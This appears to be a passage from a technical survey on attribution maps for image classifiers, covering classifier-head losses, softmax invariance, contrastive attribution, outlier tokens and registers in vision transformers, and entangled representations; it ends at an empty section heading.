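$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(z_y) - \sum_{k \neq y} \log\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The fraction in the first loss is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Cross-entropy depends only on how the logits compare with one another. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so the correct class needs a logit well above zero and every other class needs one well below zero.

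To score the maps, the researchers arranged nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid. They computed the attribution for one of the classes and measured what share of the positive credit fell on that class's image. A map that spreads credit evenly scores one ninth, or about 11 percent. So does a map that highlights all nine objects equally, which means that the test mainly measures how specific a map is to its class. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores in percent were:

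| Backbone | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 23 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 |
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 |

Changing the loss for one linear layer raised every score by at least 18 points. The advantage was inconsistent for gradient times input and for GradCAM, a method that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, sums them and sets negative values to zero. For gradient times input, noise in the backbone's gradients may hide the head's effect. The broad pattern also held for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each as a token.

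The effect of a deeper head depended on how the researchers built it. Conventional multilayer heads localized worse than linear ones on ImageNet, whereas heads made of B-cos units localized better. A B-cos unit has a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and outputs

$$|\cos(h, w)|^{B-1}\,(w \cdot h)$$

with $B$ greater than 1. The output shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions, so training favours weights that line up with patterns in the input. For any given input, a stack of such units also reduces to a single linear map, which gives exact contributions. Both kinds of deeper head can combine features in ways that a linear head cannot, so the additional capacity alone does not explain the better maps.

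### Softmax and the shifted weights

Gairola and colleagues trace the difference between the losses to a property of softmax. Suppose someone adds the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Every logit then rises by $v \cdot h$, and the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + v \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + v \cdot h}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every image. But the credit that feature $i$ receives for the logit of class $k$, which is its activation times its weight, changes from $h_i w_{k,i}$ to $h_i (w_{k,i} + v_i)$.

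For example, suppose an image has features $h = (1, 1)$, where the first feature comes from the grid cell that shows class 1 and the second from another cell. Class 1 has the weights $(2, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$. The logits are 2 and 1, which gives class 1 a probability of 73 percent. Its credit is $(2, 0)$, all of it in the correct cell. Adding $v = (0, 3)$ to both weight vectors changes them to $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 4)$. The logits become 5 and 4, so the probability is still 73 percent. The credit for class 1 is now $(2, 3)$, and only 40 percent of it falls in the correct cell.

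If class 1 is the correct answer, cross-entropy is 0.31 for both heads. Binary cross-entropy is 1.44 for the first head and 4.02 for the second, mostly because the second head gives class 2 a logit of 4 when that logit should be negative. Training with binary cross-entropy would therefore push the weights away from the second head, unlike training with cross-entropy.

Gairola and colleagues produced the same effect with full-sized heads. They constructed two heads that are equivalent under softmax, and one scored 65.7 percent for localization while the other scored 11.9 percent, barely above chance. The representation and predictions were the same for both heads, so they can't explain the gap.

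Both maps in the worked example are faithful to their logits. The credits $(2, 3)$ add up to 5, the logit of the shifted head, and removing the second feature would lower that logit by 3. But this map is misleading as an explanation of why the network chose class 1, because the added 3 raises both classes equally and doesn't affect the choice. The difference between the maps is consistent with implementation invariance, because the two heads compute different logits but the same probabilities. Integrated gradients may therefore differ between the heads when applied to a logit, but must agree when applied to a probability.

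Srinivas and Fleuret altered gradients by adding the same function to every logit, and adding $v$ to the weights is the special case where that function is $v \cdot h(x)$. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), they concluded that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, although much of the saliency literature relies on them.

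Because of the invariance, cross-entropy has the same value for good and bad shifts, but its gradient limits which shift a trained head can have. For an image with representation $h$, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over all classes. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the average of the class weights at its starting value, apart from any shrinkage from weight decay, so the head does not drift to an arbitrary shift.

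With binary cross-entropy, the gradient for class $k$'s weights is $(\sigma(z_k) - y_k)\,h$, and the sum over classes need not be zero. Training on each ImageNet photograph lowers the weights of 999 classes along $h$ and raises those of one. Features that occur in many classes should therefore count against most of them, and the other eight cells in a grid contain many such features. This is probably a large part of why the maps become more specific. It does not explain why GradCAM fails to benefit consistently, since shifting the weights changes GradCAM's attributions too.

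### Attributing the difference between classes

One remedy, called contrastive attribution, is to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, without changing the head. This difference does not depend on $v$, because $(w_1 + v) - (w_2 + v) = w_1 - w_2$. In the example, the credit for class 1 over class 2 is $(2, -1)$ before and after the shift. The second feature gets −1 because it is evidence for class 2, which the original credit of $(2, 0)$ did not show.

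With more than two classes, the chosen class can be compared with the others in several ways. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts from the chosen class's logit either the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, or their log-sum-exp, $\log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$. Using the log-sum-exp makes the target equal to the log-odds of the class, $\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. The mean gives each irrelevant class the same weight as a close competitor, so if the network almost classified a husky as a wolf, the attribution may not explain why it chose husky over wolf.

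Another way is to start the backward pass from the probability instead of the logit. For a linear head,

$$\nabla_h\, p_c = p_c \Big( w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k \Big)$$

and a common $v$ again cancels, because the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplied by the features, this gives about $(0.39, -0.20)$ for both heads in the example, which is proportional to $(2, -1)$. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind, corrected parts of it and extended it to vision transformers with good results. Some attribution methods first needed changes, such as the removal of a ReLU.

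Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, work out the consequences for heat maps. They start from HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position of the last convolutional layer and adds up the channels. With a linear head that has no constant term, the resulting map $A_k$ adds up to the logit of class $k$. They prove that adding any map $M$ to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the highlighted area could be anywhere. The differences $C_{(k,k')} = A_k - A_{k'}$ do not change, and they determine the probability completely:

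$$p_k = \left( \sum_{k'} \exp\Big( -\sum_{i,j} \big(C_{(k,k')}\big)_{ij} \Big) \right)^{-1}$$

In the worked example, the contrast with class 2 sums to 1 and the contrast of class 1 with itself is 0, which gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73 percent again.

A linear head has somewhat less freedom than the theorem allows. A shift $v$ in such a head adds the map $M_{ij} = v \cdot a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the activation vector at position $(i,j)$. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and usually 49 positions in its last layer, so for a single image, some $v$ will generally produce any given map. But the head uses the same $v$ for all images, so a shift chosen to add a particular map to one image will not also add whatever map we want to the others.

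Setpal and Liu need the contrast for training as well as explanation. They want a network to rely on the object instead of the background, so they penalise credit that falls outside an object mask. If they applied the penalty to the ordinary maps, training could reduce it partly by shifting the maps without changing any prediction. They start with a ResNet-50 that separates waterbirds from landbirds with 98 percent accuracy on the usual backgrounds and 41 percent when the backgrounds are swapped. A contrastive map of that network should still highlight the water, because water influences its predictions.

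Attributing probabilities rather than logits does not help every method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks that respond to a planted trigger, so the researchers know which pixels drive the prediction. They chose probabilities for the GradCAM family but logits for gradient-based and path-integration methods. The difference between the two targets shrank as the number of classes grew.

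### A copied head trained with binary cross-entropy

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) is the closest independent test of the head's role. It freezes the backbone and softmax head of trained classifiers, then adds a second head of the same design with new weights, trained with binary cross-entropy. The softmax head still picks the class, and the new head supplies the attribution map. Strictly speaking, the map then explains a different classifier from the one that made the decision, though both use the same representation.

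Oh and Noh masked each photograph of a bird or car with its own heat map and measured how much the score of the predicted class dropped. The new head reduced the average drop in 17 of 20 comparisons across two backbones, two datasets and five methods. The average drop fell from 44.2 to 13.9 percent on birds and from 48.9 to 3.8 percent on cars for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of GradCAM, on ResNet-50. These numbers look better than they are, because a map that leaves most of the image visible causes little drop even if it is wrong. Fake-CAM, the deliberately wrong method, achieved a small drop this way.

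Oh and Noh also tested localization on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the highlighted area and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with the true box. They tried the new head with its weights as trained and with negative weights set to zero. The table gives the percentage of images with sufficient overlap.

| Backbone and method | Softmax head | New head, all weights | New head, negative weights set to zero |
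|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| VGG-16, GradCAM | 49.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.8 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 55.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

With all its weights, the new head localized worse than the softmax head in three of the four rows. Setting its negative weights to zero reversed the drop for CAM and produced small gains, but the comparison doesn't include a softmax head with its negative weights zeroed, so the gains may come from the zeroing rather than the training loss.

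The grid and box tests measure different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the large gains on grids. A head trained with binary cross-entropy learns to treat shared features, such as fur, as evidence against most classes. This removes credit from the other animals on a grid, but on a single photograph of a dog it may remove credit from much of the dog, leaving a class-specific map that is too small for the box.

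The details of training matter as much as the choice of loss. Each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for 999, so Oh and Noh normally weight the positive term 999 times as heavily. Without this weighting, GradCAM's overlap score on VGG-16 fell from 59.4 to 12.5 percent, even though the frozen backbone and the kind of loss were the same.

### How much the backbone still contributes

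Gairola and colleagues write in their abstract that the training of the classification layer, which holds less than 10 percent of the parameters, matters much more than the pretraining scheme. They also rank the training of the head above pretraining in their conference poster.

Their scores for ResNet-50 with layer-wise relevance propagation do not support that ranking. Changing the head moved the score by 18 to 40 points. Across backbones, scores ranged from 9 to 52 with a cross-entropy head and from 32 to 92 with a binary cross-entropy head, so the better head widened the gap between the best and worst backbones from 43 to 60 points. A supervised backbone with the binary cross-entropy head scored lower than MoCov2, BYOL or DINO with the cross-entropy head.

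Representation quality may not explain all of the remaining gap. Layer-wise relevance propagation depends on the internal layers, so it may suit some backbones better than others. The supervised backbone had trained on labels but came last in the ranking, so a backbone's value for classification need not match its score on this test.

All five backbones were strong, widely used models, so the study cannot show what a better head would do for a poor one. In maps computed from the last layer, a linear head gives each position the credit $w_k \cdot a_{ij}$. If the backbone produces the same activation vector on the object and on the background, every linear head gives both positions equal credit, whatever loss trained it. Contrastive attribution cannot separate them either, because it only replaces $w_k$ with a difference of weights. An experiment that used the same two heads on backbones of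 graded quality, including partly trained ones, would show how poor a backbone must be before this limit takes effect.

Localization is also only a proxy for faithfulness, though the grid makes it a better one than usual because a picture of a dog should contain little evidence for a boat. But when Gairola and colleagues deleted pixels according to their attribution and tracked the network's output, the results were mixed. The evidence that binary cross-entropy heads make attribution maps more class-specific is thus much stronger than the evidence that they make them more faithful.

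In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found that replacing the classifier head on frozen DINOv2 backbones had little effect on patch decoding. This method applies a vision transformer's classifier head to each patch token as if it were the class token, the extra token that normally feeds the head. It gives a class score at each patch but does not estimate the patch's effect on the output, so it is not attribution in the sense used so far. The researchers measured how often the patches on an object scored higher for its class than the background patches did. New heads changed this rate by at most 5.1 percentage points and never changed the overall pattern.

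By contrast, the results differed greatly between backbones. The object outscored the background 98.4 percent of the time for a standard ViT-B/16, but only 2.0 percent of the time for a CLIP model of the same size. The figure was 6.4 percent for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss. All the classifiers in the comparison were accurate. The inversion, in which the background outscores the object, did not depend on register tokens, which researchers add to absorb the outlier tokens that some of these models produce.

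Schaffer and colleagues also prove that such an inversion need not come from a defect. They built a one-layer transformer for a toy task with a known best classifier, in which a single number $\alpha$ scales part of the attention layer. With suitable weights elsewhere, the network computes that classifier exactly for every positive $\alpha$ and for every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. On average, the object's patches score above the background when $\alpha$ is positive and below it when $\alpha$ is −1 or below. The logits are identical in both cases, so integrated gradients from the input to a logit would give the same map.

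## Outlier tokens in vision transformers

Patch decoding, the method that Schaffer and colleagues studied, displays a token's score at the patch where the token started. Attention maps do the same with attention weights. Both methods rely on each token still representing its patch after many layers of processing. In many vision transformers, a small share of tokens no longer represent their patches, and these tokens often receive a large part of the attention. This known defect in the representation makes attention maps, a popular kind of attribution, misleading, even though it doesn't reduce the model's classification accuracy.

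### From patches to an attention map

A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a code for the patch's position to it. A class token, which has no patch, brings the total to 197. Each layer then applies self-attention, which passes information between tokens, and a small MLP, which processes each token separately.

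For self-attention, every token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. If the class token has the query $q$, and the other tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the class token receives

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. An attention map shows the last layer's weights, usually averaged over several parallel attention heads, in a grid that matches the layout of the patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls the reasoning behind such maps the patch integration assumption. The assumption is that the class token's output is a weighted average of patch features, so the weights should show which patches the output came from.

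This reasoning can fail in several ways. Token $i$ contributes $a_i v_i$, so if its value vector is short, it contributes little even when its weight is large. The class token can also draw on tokens that don't correspond to any patch, or on its own state from the previous layer. By the last layer, token $i$ has also exchanged information with all the others many times, which is why *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) advises against treating raw attention weights as measures of importance.

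*Where To Look?* (2026) estimates each token's causal contribution and correlates it with the overlap between the token's patch and the object's box. But as *SAP-ViT* (2026) points out, the position of an influential output token does not necessarily identify the input region responsible, and a better measure of the token's importance does not solve this problem.

For most tokens, the assumption seems reasonable. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs images from a vision transformer's tokens. Altering a token disturbed only that token's patch in the reconstruction.

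### High-norm tokens in the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines why DINOv2, the successor to DINO, outperformed most models on many tasks but did badly at object discovery, which DINO's features had made possible. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background, and the tokens at those spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37 percent exceeded 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Their patches looked very much like the neighbouring patches, as in a uniform background.

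The researchers trained linear probes to find out what the outlier tokens contain. A probe that predicted a token's position in the grid was right 41.7 percent of the time on ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent on outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch. But a single outlier was much better than a single ordinary token for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier reached 79.1 percent accuracy with one outlier token per image and 17.1 percent with one ordinary token, compared with 87.3 percent with the class token.

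Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches that add little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. They therefore retrained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values instead of patches and are not used in the output. This removed the outliers among the patch tokens. The remaining tokens hardly changed. A position probe scored 66.3 percent on the ordinary tokens of a model without registers and 65.8 percent on the tokens of a model with four registers.

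### A few neurons create the outliers

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to avoid it. They first looked for the source of the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by tracking the largest token norm across layers on 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token's attention to the outliers rose right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the strongest outlier. These neurons were also active at the other outliers in the image and almost nowhere else.

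The researchers found such neurons automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over all outlier positions in a set of images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages. They used 10 of these "register neurons" in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large version of DINOv2. They then copied each neuron's highest activation in an image to a chosen position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared at the chosen position and drew the class token's attention. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations.

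The method also provides a causal test of whether outliers lose their local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. This attack succeeded 50.5 percent of the time, but only 7.5 percent of the time when Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the patches with the writing. Covering the writing in the image itself had nearly the same effect, reducing the success rate to 7.6 percent.

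One way to clean an attention map is to move the outlier activations to an added token outside the image. This token starts as a vector of zeros, and it is called a test-time register because it needs no training.

However, when the researchers set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. Giving each attention head an extra fixed key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images, brought it back to 71.3 percent. Since this replacement is the same for every image, OpenCLIP's accuracy apparently does not depend on what an outlier stores about a particular image. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the outlier may simply receive weight that is not useful elsewhere.

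### Accuracy, object discovery and segmentation

Jiang and colleagues compared the models on several tasks. For ImageNet, they trained a linear probe on the frozen features. For object discovery, they used LOST, an algorithm that needs no labels. It compares the patch features within an image, picks the patch that resembles the fewest others as a seed, adds similar patches and draws a box around them. The score is the percentage of images with a correctly placed box. For segmentation, they divided each attention map into object and background, then measured how much the object region overlapped with a hand-drawn outline. This score is the shared area divided by the combined area (mean IoU).

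| Model | ImageNet probe (%) | Object discovery, VOC 2007 (%) | Segmentation, mean IoU (%) | Segmentation, pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 86.7 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 86.3 | 53.8 | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 74.2 |

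The ImageNet probe did not reveal the defect in DINOv2. Its accuracy was 86.3 percent before and after the repair, while object discovery rose by more than 21 points. In probes of single tokens from the same model, an outlier token gave 84.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet and a token from the centre of the image gave only 73.3 percent. Classification accuracy would therefore have favoured the outlier tokens, even though they had lost information about their patches. The defect showed up only when Darcet and colleagues probed for position and pixels, so a high score on one property is weak evidence that a representation is suitable for attribution.

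The same kind of defect can affect one use of a representation but not another. OpenCLIP's object discovery score barely changed, but its attention maps improved by 5.3 points on mean IoU. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because the step that computes OpenCLIP's value vectors seems to filter out the outliers. LOST can work from the values, where the object already stands out clearly, while an attention map comes from the queries and keys, where the outliers are still visible.

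If outlier tokens have short value vectors, the attention map also exaggerates how much they contribute to the output. Suppose an outlier has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a patch on a dog has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The outlier looks six times as bright on the map, but it adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while the dog patch adds one of length 0.2.

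A noisy map can still accurately record attention between tokens. The class token does give the outlier tokens large weights, and when Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers, the weights moved with them. But a bright spot in the sky doesn't show that the sky influenced the prediction, because in DINOv2 the token at that position may mostly hold information about the rest of the image. If so, the map is unfaithful as an attribution to parts of the input.

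A cleaner map also leaves part of the computation unexplained. After the repair, the class token still gives weight to the outlier activations, but they now belong to a token outside the image, which the map does not display. The map therefore omits this part of the computation instead of assigning it to the wrong place in the image.

The maps from DINOv2 with trained registers had a lower mean IoU than those from the original DINOv2 (33.9 against 38.3) but a higher pixel accuracy (91.4 against 87.6 percent). The two measures can diverge because pixel accuracy also counts the background pixels that a map correctly leaves unmarked. If an object covers a tenth of the image, a map that marks nothing gets 90 percent of the pixels right but has no overlap with the object. The trained-register model's maps may therefore mark less of the background but also miss more of the object. That model was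 also trained separately, so the difference may not come from the registers. The test-time register changes only the activations of an existing model, so separate training cannot explain the slight rise in mean IoU it produced.

### Clean maps that leave out most of the computation

With registers, the class token's attention output has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

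An attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. Suppose the patches showing a dog receive a total weight of 0.08, the background patches 0.02 and the registers 0.90. Rescaling the patch weights for display puts 80 percent of the visible attention on the dog, and the map would look the same if the registers had received no weight.

Lappe and Giese found that in the last layer of DINOv2 with registers, the class token attends mainly to patches in the small and base versions, but more to the registers in the large and giant versions. They then blocked the class token's attention to either the registers or the patches, and measured how closely the resulting vectors arranged the same images as the normal output did. With attention to the registers blocked, the match was almost perfect for the two smaller models but poor for the larger ones.

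In one example, the giant model produced a clean map, but the patch part of the output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full attention output. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the map showed almost nothing about the direction of the output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this extreme for every image.

The registers in these models also seem to carry information about the particular image. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but a few extremely large coordinates dominate that comparison. The network scales them down before it computes attention, so smaller coordinates that vary from image to image can still have an effect. In OpenCLIP, by contrast, a constant could replace the outliers without loss of accuracy.

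Removing the registers does not restore the link between patches and output in the giant model. There, the class token's output comes mostly from its own earlier state, which a skip connection adds to the attention output. That information must have come from the patches at some point, but a map of the last layer cannot show where. Methods that attribute the output to pixels, such as integrated gradients, account for all these routes without assuming that a token represents its patch.

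### Which models have outliers

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more models. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2 but found that several do not hold generally.

In the large DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that receive very high attention without an unusual norm. Darcet and colleagues had treated bright spots in attention maps and high-norm tokens as the same thing, but a search for high norms would miss these tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that model size alone did not predict whether a model had outliers. Outliers appeared in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images, but not in the original DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. OpenCLIP's base version had at least as many as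 its huge version.

For each model, they defined the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms as outliers and trained linear probes to predict position and image class. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from ordinary tokens, then from outliers. Swin-S and PVT-b2 are hierarchical transformers, which combine patches into coarser grids in deeper layers.

| Model | Position | Image class |
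|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5 → 7.6 | 50.0 → 68.3 |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1 → 19.2 | 55.6 → 57.0 |
| DeiT3, medium | 7.5 → 7.1 | 69.2 → 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8 → 8.2 | 59.2 → 69.5 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 → 13.4 | 74.1 → 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 → 100.0 | 69.3 → 63.5 |

Outliers in DeiT3 and OpenCLIP classify images about 10 points better than ordinary tokens, which supports the claim that they hold global information. The evidence that outliers lose information about their position is weaker outside DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers also did worse at predicting position in these smaller models, but OpenCLIP's outliers gave the exact position slightly more often than its ordinary tokens, although their average error was larger. The ordinary tokens of both models also do badly on this test, so there is little position information to lose. The evidence that outliers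 lose pixel content is more consistent, since they were worse at reconstructing their patch in all four non-hierarchical models.

The pattern changes in the hierarchical models. Position can be predicted perfectly from PVT-b2's high-norm tokens, but they are worse for classification, so it would be a mistake to treat them as displaced global storage. Defining outliers by a percentage also labels tokens as outliers in models that have no real ones, such as the small DINOv2, where the top 2 percent of tokens classify images about as well as the rest. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) also selects a fixed share, the top 2.37 percent at layer 8 of DINOv2.

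Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on DINOv2, which has pretrained versions that include them. Registers removed the artifacts from the giant model's attention maps, and accuracy rose slightly at every model size. Some recent designs include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in all its models. *DINOv3* (2025) found that registers handled outliers in a 7-billion-parameter model better than a learned attention bias, which left some high-norm patches.

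### Misplaced information without high norms

Registers remove high-norm tokens from the patches, but patch tokens with a normal norm can also hold information from elsewhere in the image. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch token most similar to the class token in each image and checked whether it lay inside the object's box. It did in 42.7 percent of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5 percent for one with registers. For OpenCLIP, the figure fell from 39.8 to 37.6 percent with registers. A ResNet reached 68.4 percent, though they used the average of all positions because it has no class token. The original DINO transformer scored only 45.3 percent, although it has no high-norm tokens.

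They then masked patches in the input image. Masking the half whose tokens were most similar to the class token did not reduce accuracy, while masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The model therefore did not need the pixels at the positions whose tokens best matched its summary of the image. Shi and colleagues infer that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training, because labels apply to whole images and attention connects all patches. Similarity to the class token does not measure influence, so these results do not show that every attribution to tokens is wrong. They do fit Schaffer and colleagues' finding that background patches can outscore the object with or without registers.

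Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer raised the share of best-matching tokens inside the box from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but reduced classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Shi and colleagues did better by changing how the network builds the class token, using only selected patch tokens for each coordinate. This raised the standard transformer's score from 42.7 to 55.1 percent, still well below the ResNet, and slightly improved classification in their tests.

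## Entangled units and overlapping concept directions

Information about an object can end up in the wrong tokens of a vision transformer, and in any network it can be mixed or scattered among the units of a layer. Comparing two networks that compute the same function with differently organised units shows most clearly how this affects attribution. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks, each of which draws a single picture.

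### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. A hidden unit's activations also form an image, which shows what the unit does for every possible input.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and bred new networks from those that produced the images they liked. Its algorithm mutated the weights and gradually added units and connections. Over many generations, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull at all 256 by 256 pixels.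 After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked identical.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the hidden layers, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden layers contain fine, irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. A second pair of networks, which draw an apple, behaved similarly. One weight in the evolved network swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem, and the stem's colour changed with the background.

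Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept, such as the shape of both halves of a face, through several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces are mixed with the pieces of other concepts. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that this may harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning.

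Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4o's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say wider training data may have hidden the fracture without removing it. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, but leaves experiments to later work.

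### Credit to coordinates and credit to units

The inputs to the skull networks are coordinates, so an attribution to input parts would measure, for example, how much a pixel's colour depends on its horizontal position. These attributions should be nearly the same for both networks. The networks agree at 65,536 points spread over a two-dimensional square, so their slopes can differ much less than those of two networks that agree on a set of photographs.

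Credit to hidden units can still differ, as in the fur and lighting example, where units mixed two properties. Fracture also changes the credit. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is its distance from the vertical axis, $|x|$. One network outputs the value of a single unit, $u = |x|$. Another outputs the sum of two units, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $l = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The table gives the gradient-times-input credit for $x$ and the activation-times-gradient credit for each unit.

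| Pixel | $x$, either network | $u$, first network | $r$, second network | $l$, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x = -2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All of these credits are faithful. Setting $r$ to zero would darken the right half of the picture and leave the left half unchanged. But averaged over the image, $r$ and $l$ each get half the credit of $u$, so sorting units by average credit would rank the same concept lower in the second network. Someone who examined only $r$ would also miss that the network treats both sides alike.

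Changing a weight, on the other hand, creates a new network. The distortions in the trained skull suggest that the network would be hard to adapt, but they don't make an attribution to its present units unfaithful. The images of the hidden units are more relevant to attribution because they show how little a reader could learn from a high score for any one unit.

### How far the skulls generalize

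These results may not apply to large models, because they come from networks that each draw one small image. The trained network was trained on a single skull whose mouth never moved, so nothing in its task rewarded representing the mouth as a part that can move. A classifier or a language model is trained on many variations of the same concept, and reusing one mechanism for all of them may be the easiest way to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and so on. Until someone does this, the results are evidence that entanglement can happen, but little evidence of how common it is.

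The comparison also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors kept breeding from networks whose offspring looked interesting, which indirectly selected for weights that change the picture in recognisable ways. Training by gradient descent involved no such selection. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, who ran the same evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got much more bloated networks. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

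Another objection is that the trained network may be well organised along directions that don't line up with its units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the principal components of each layer, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. These looked slightly more orderly than the units but far less orderly than the evolved network. Changing the weights along random directions still distorted the trained skull, while the evolved one changed in meaningful ways. Networks with only ReLU units were disorganised too. These judgements all rest on pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The published examples of weight changes are a selection, though the researchers released the complete set.

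### Concept activation vectors

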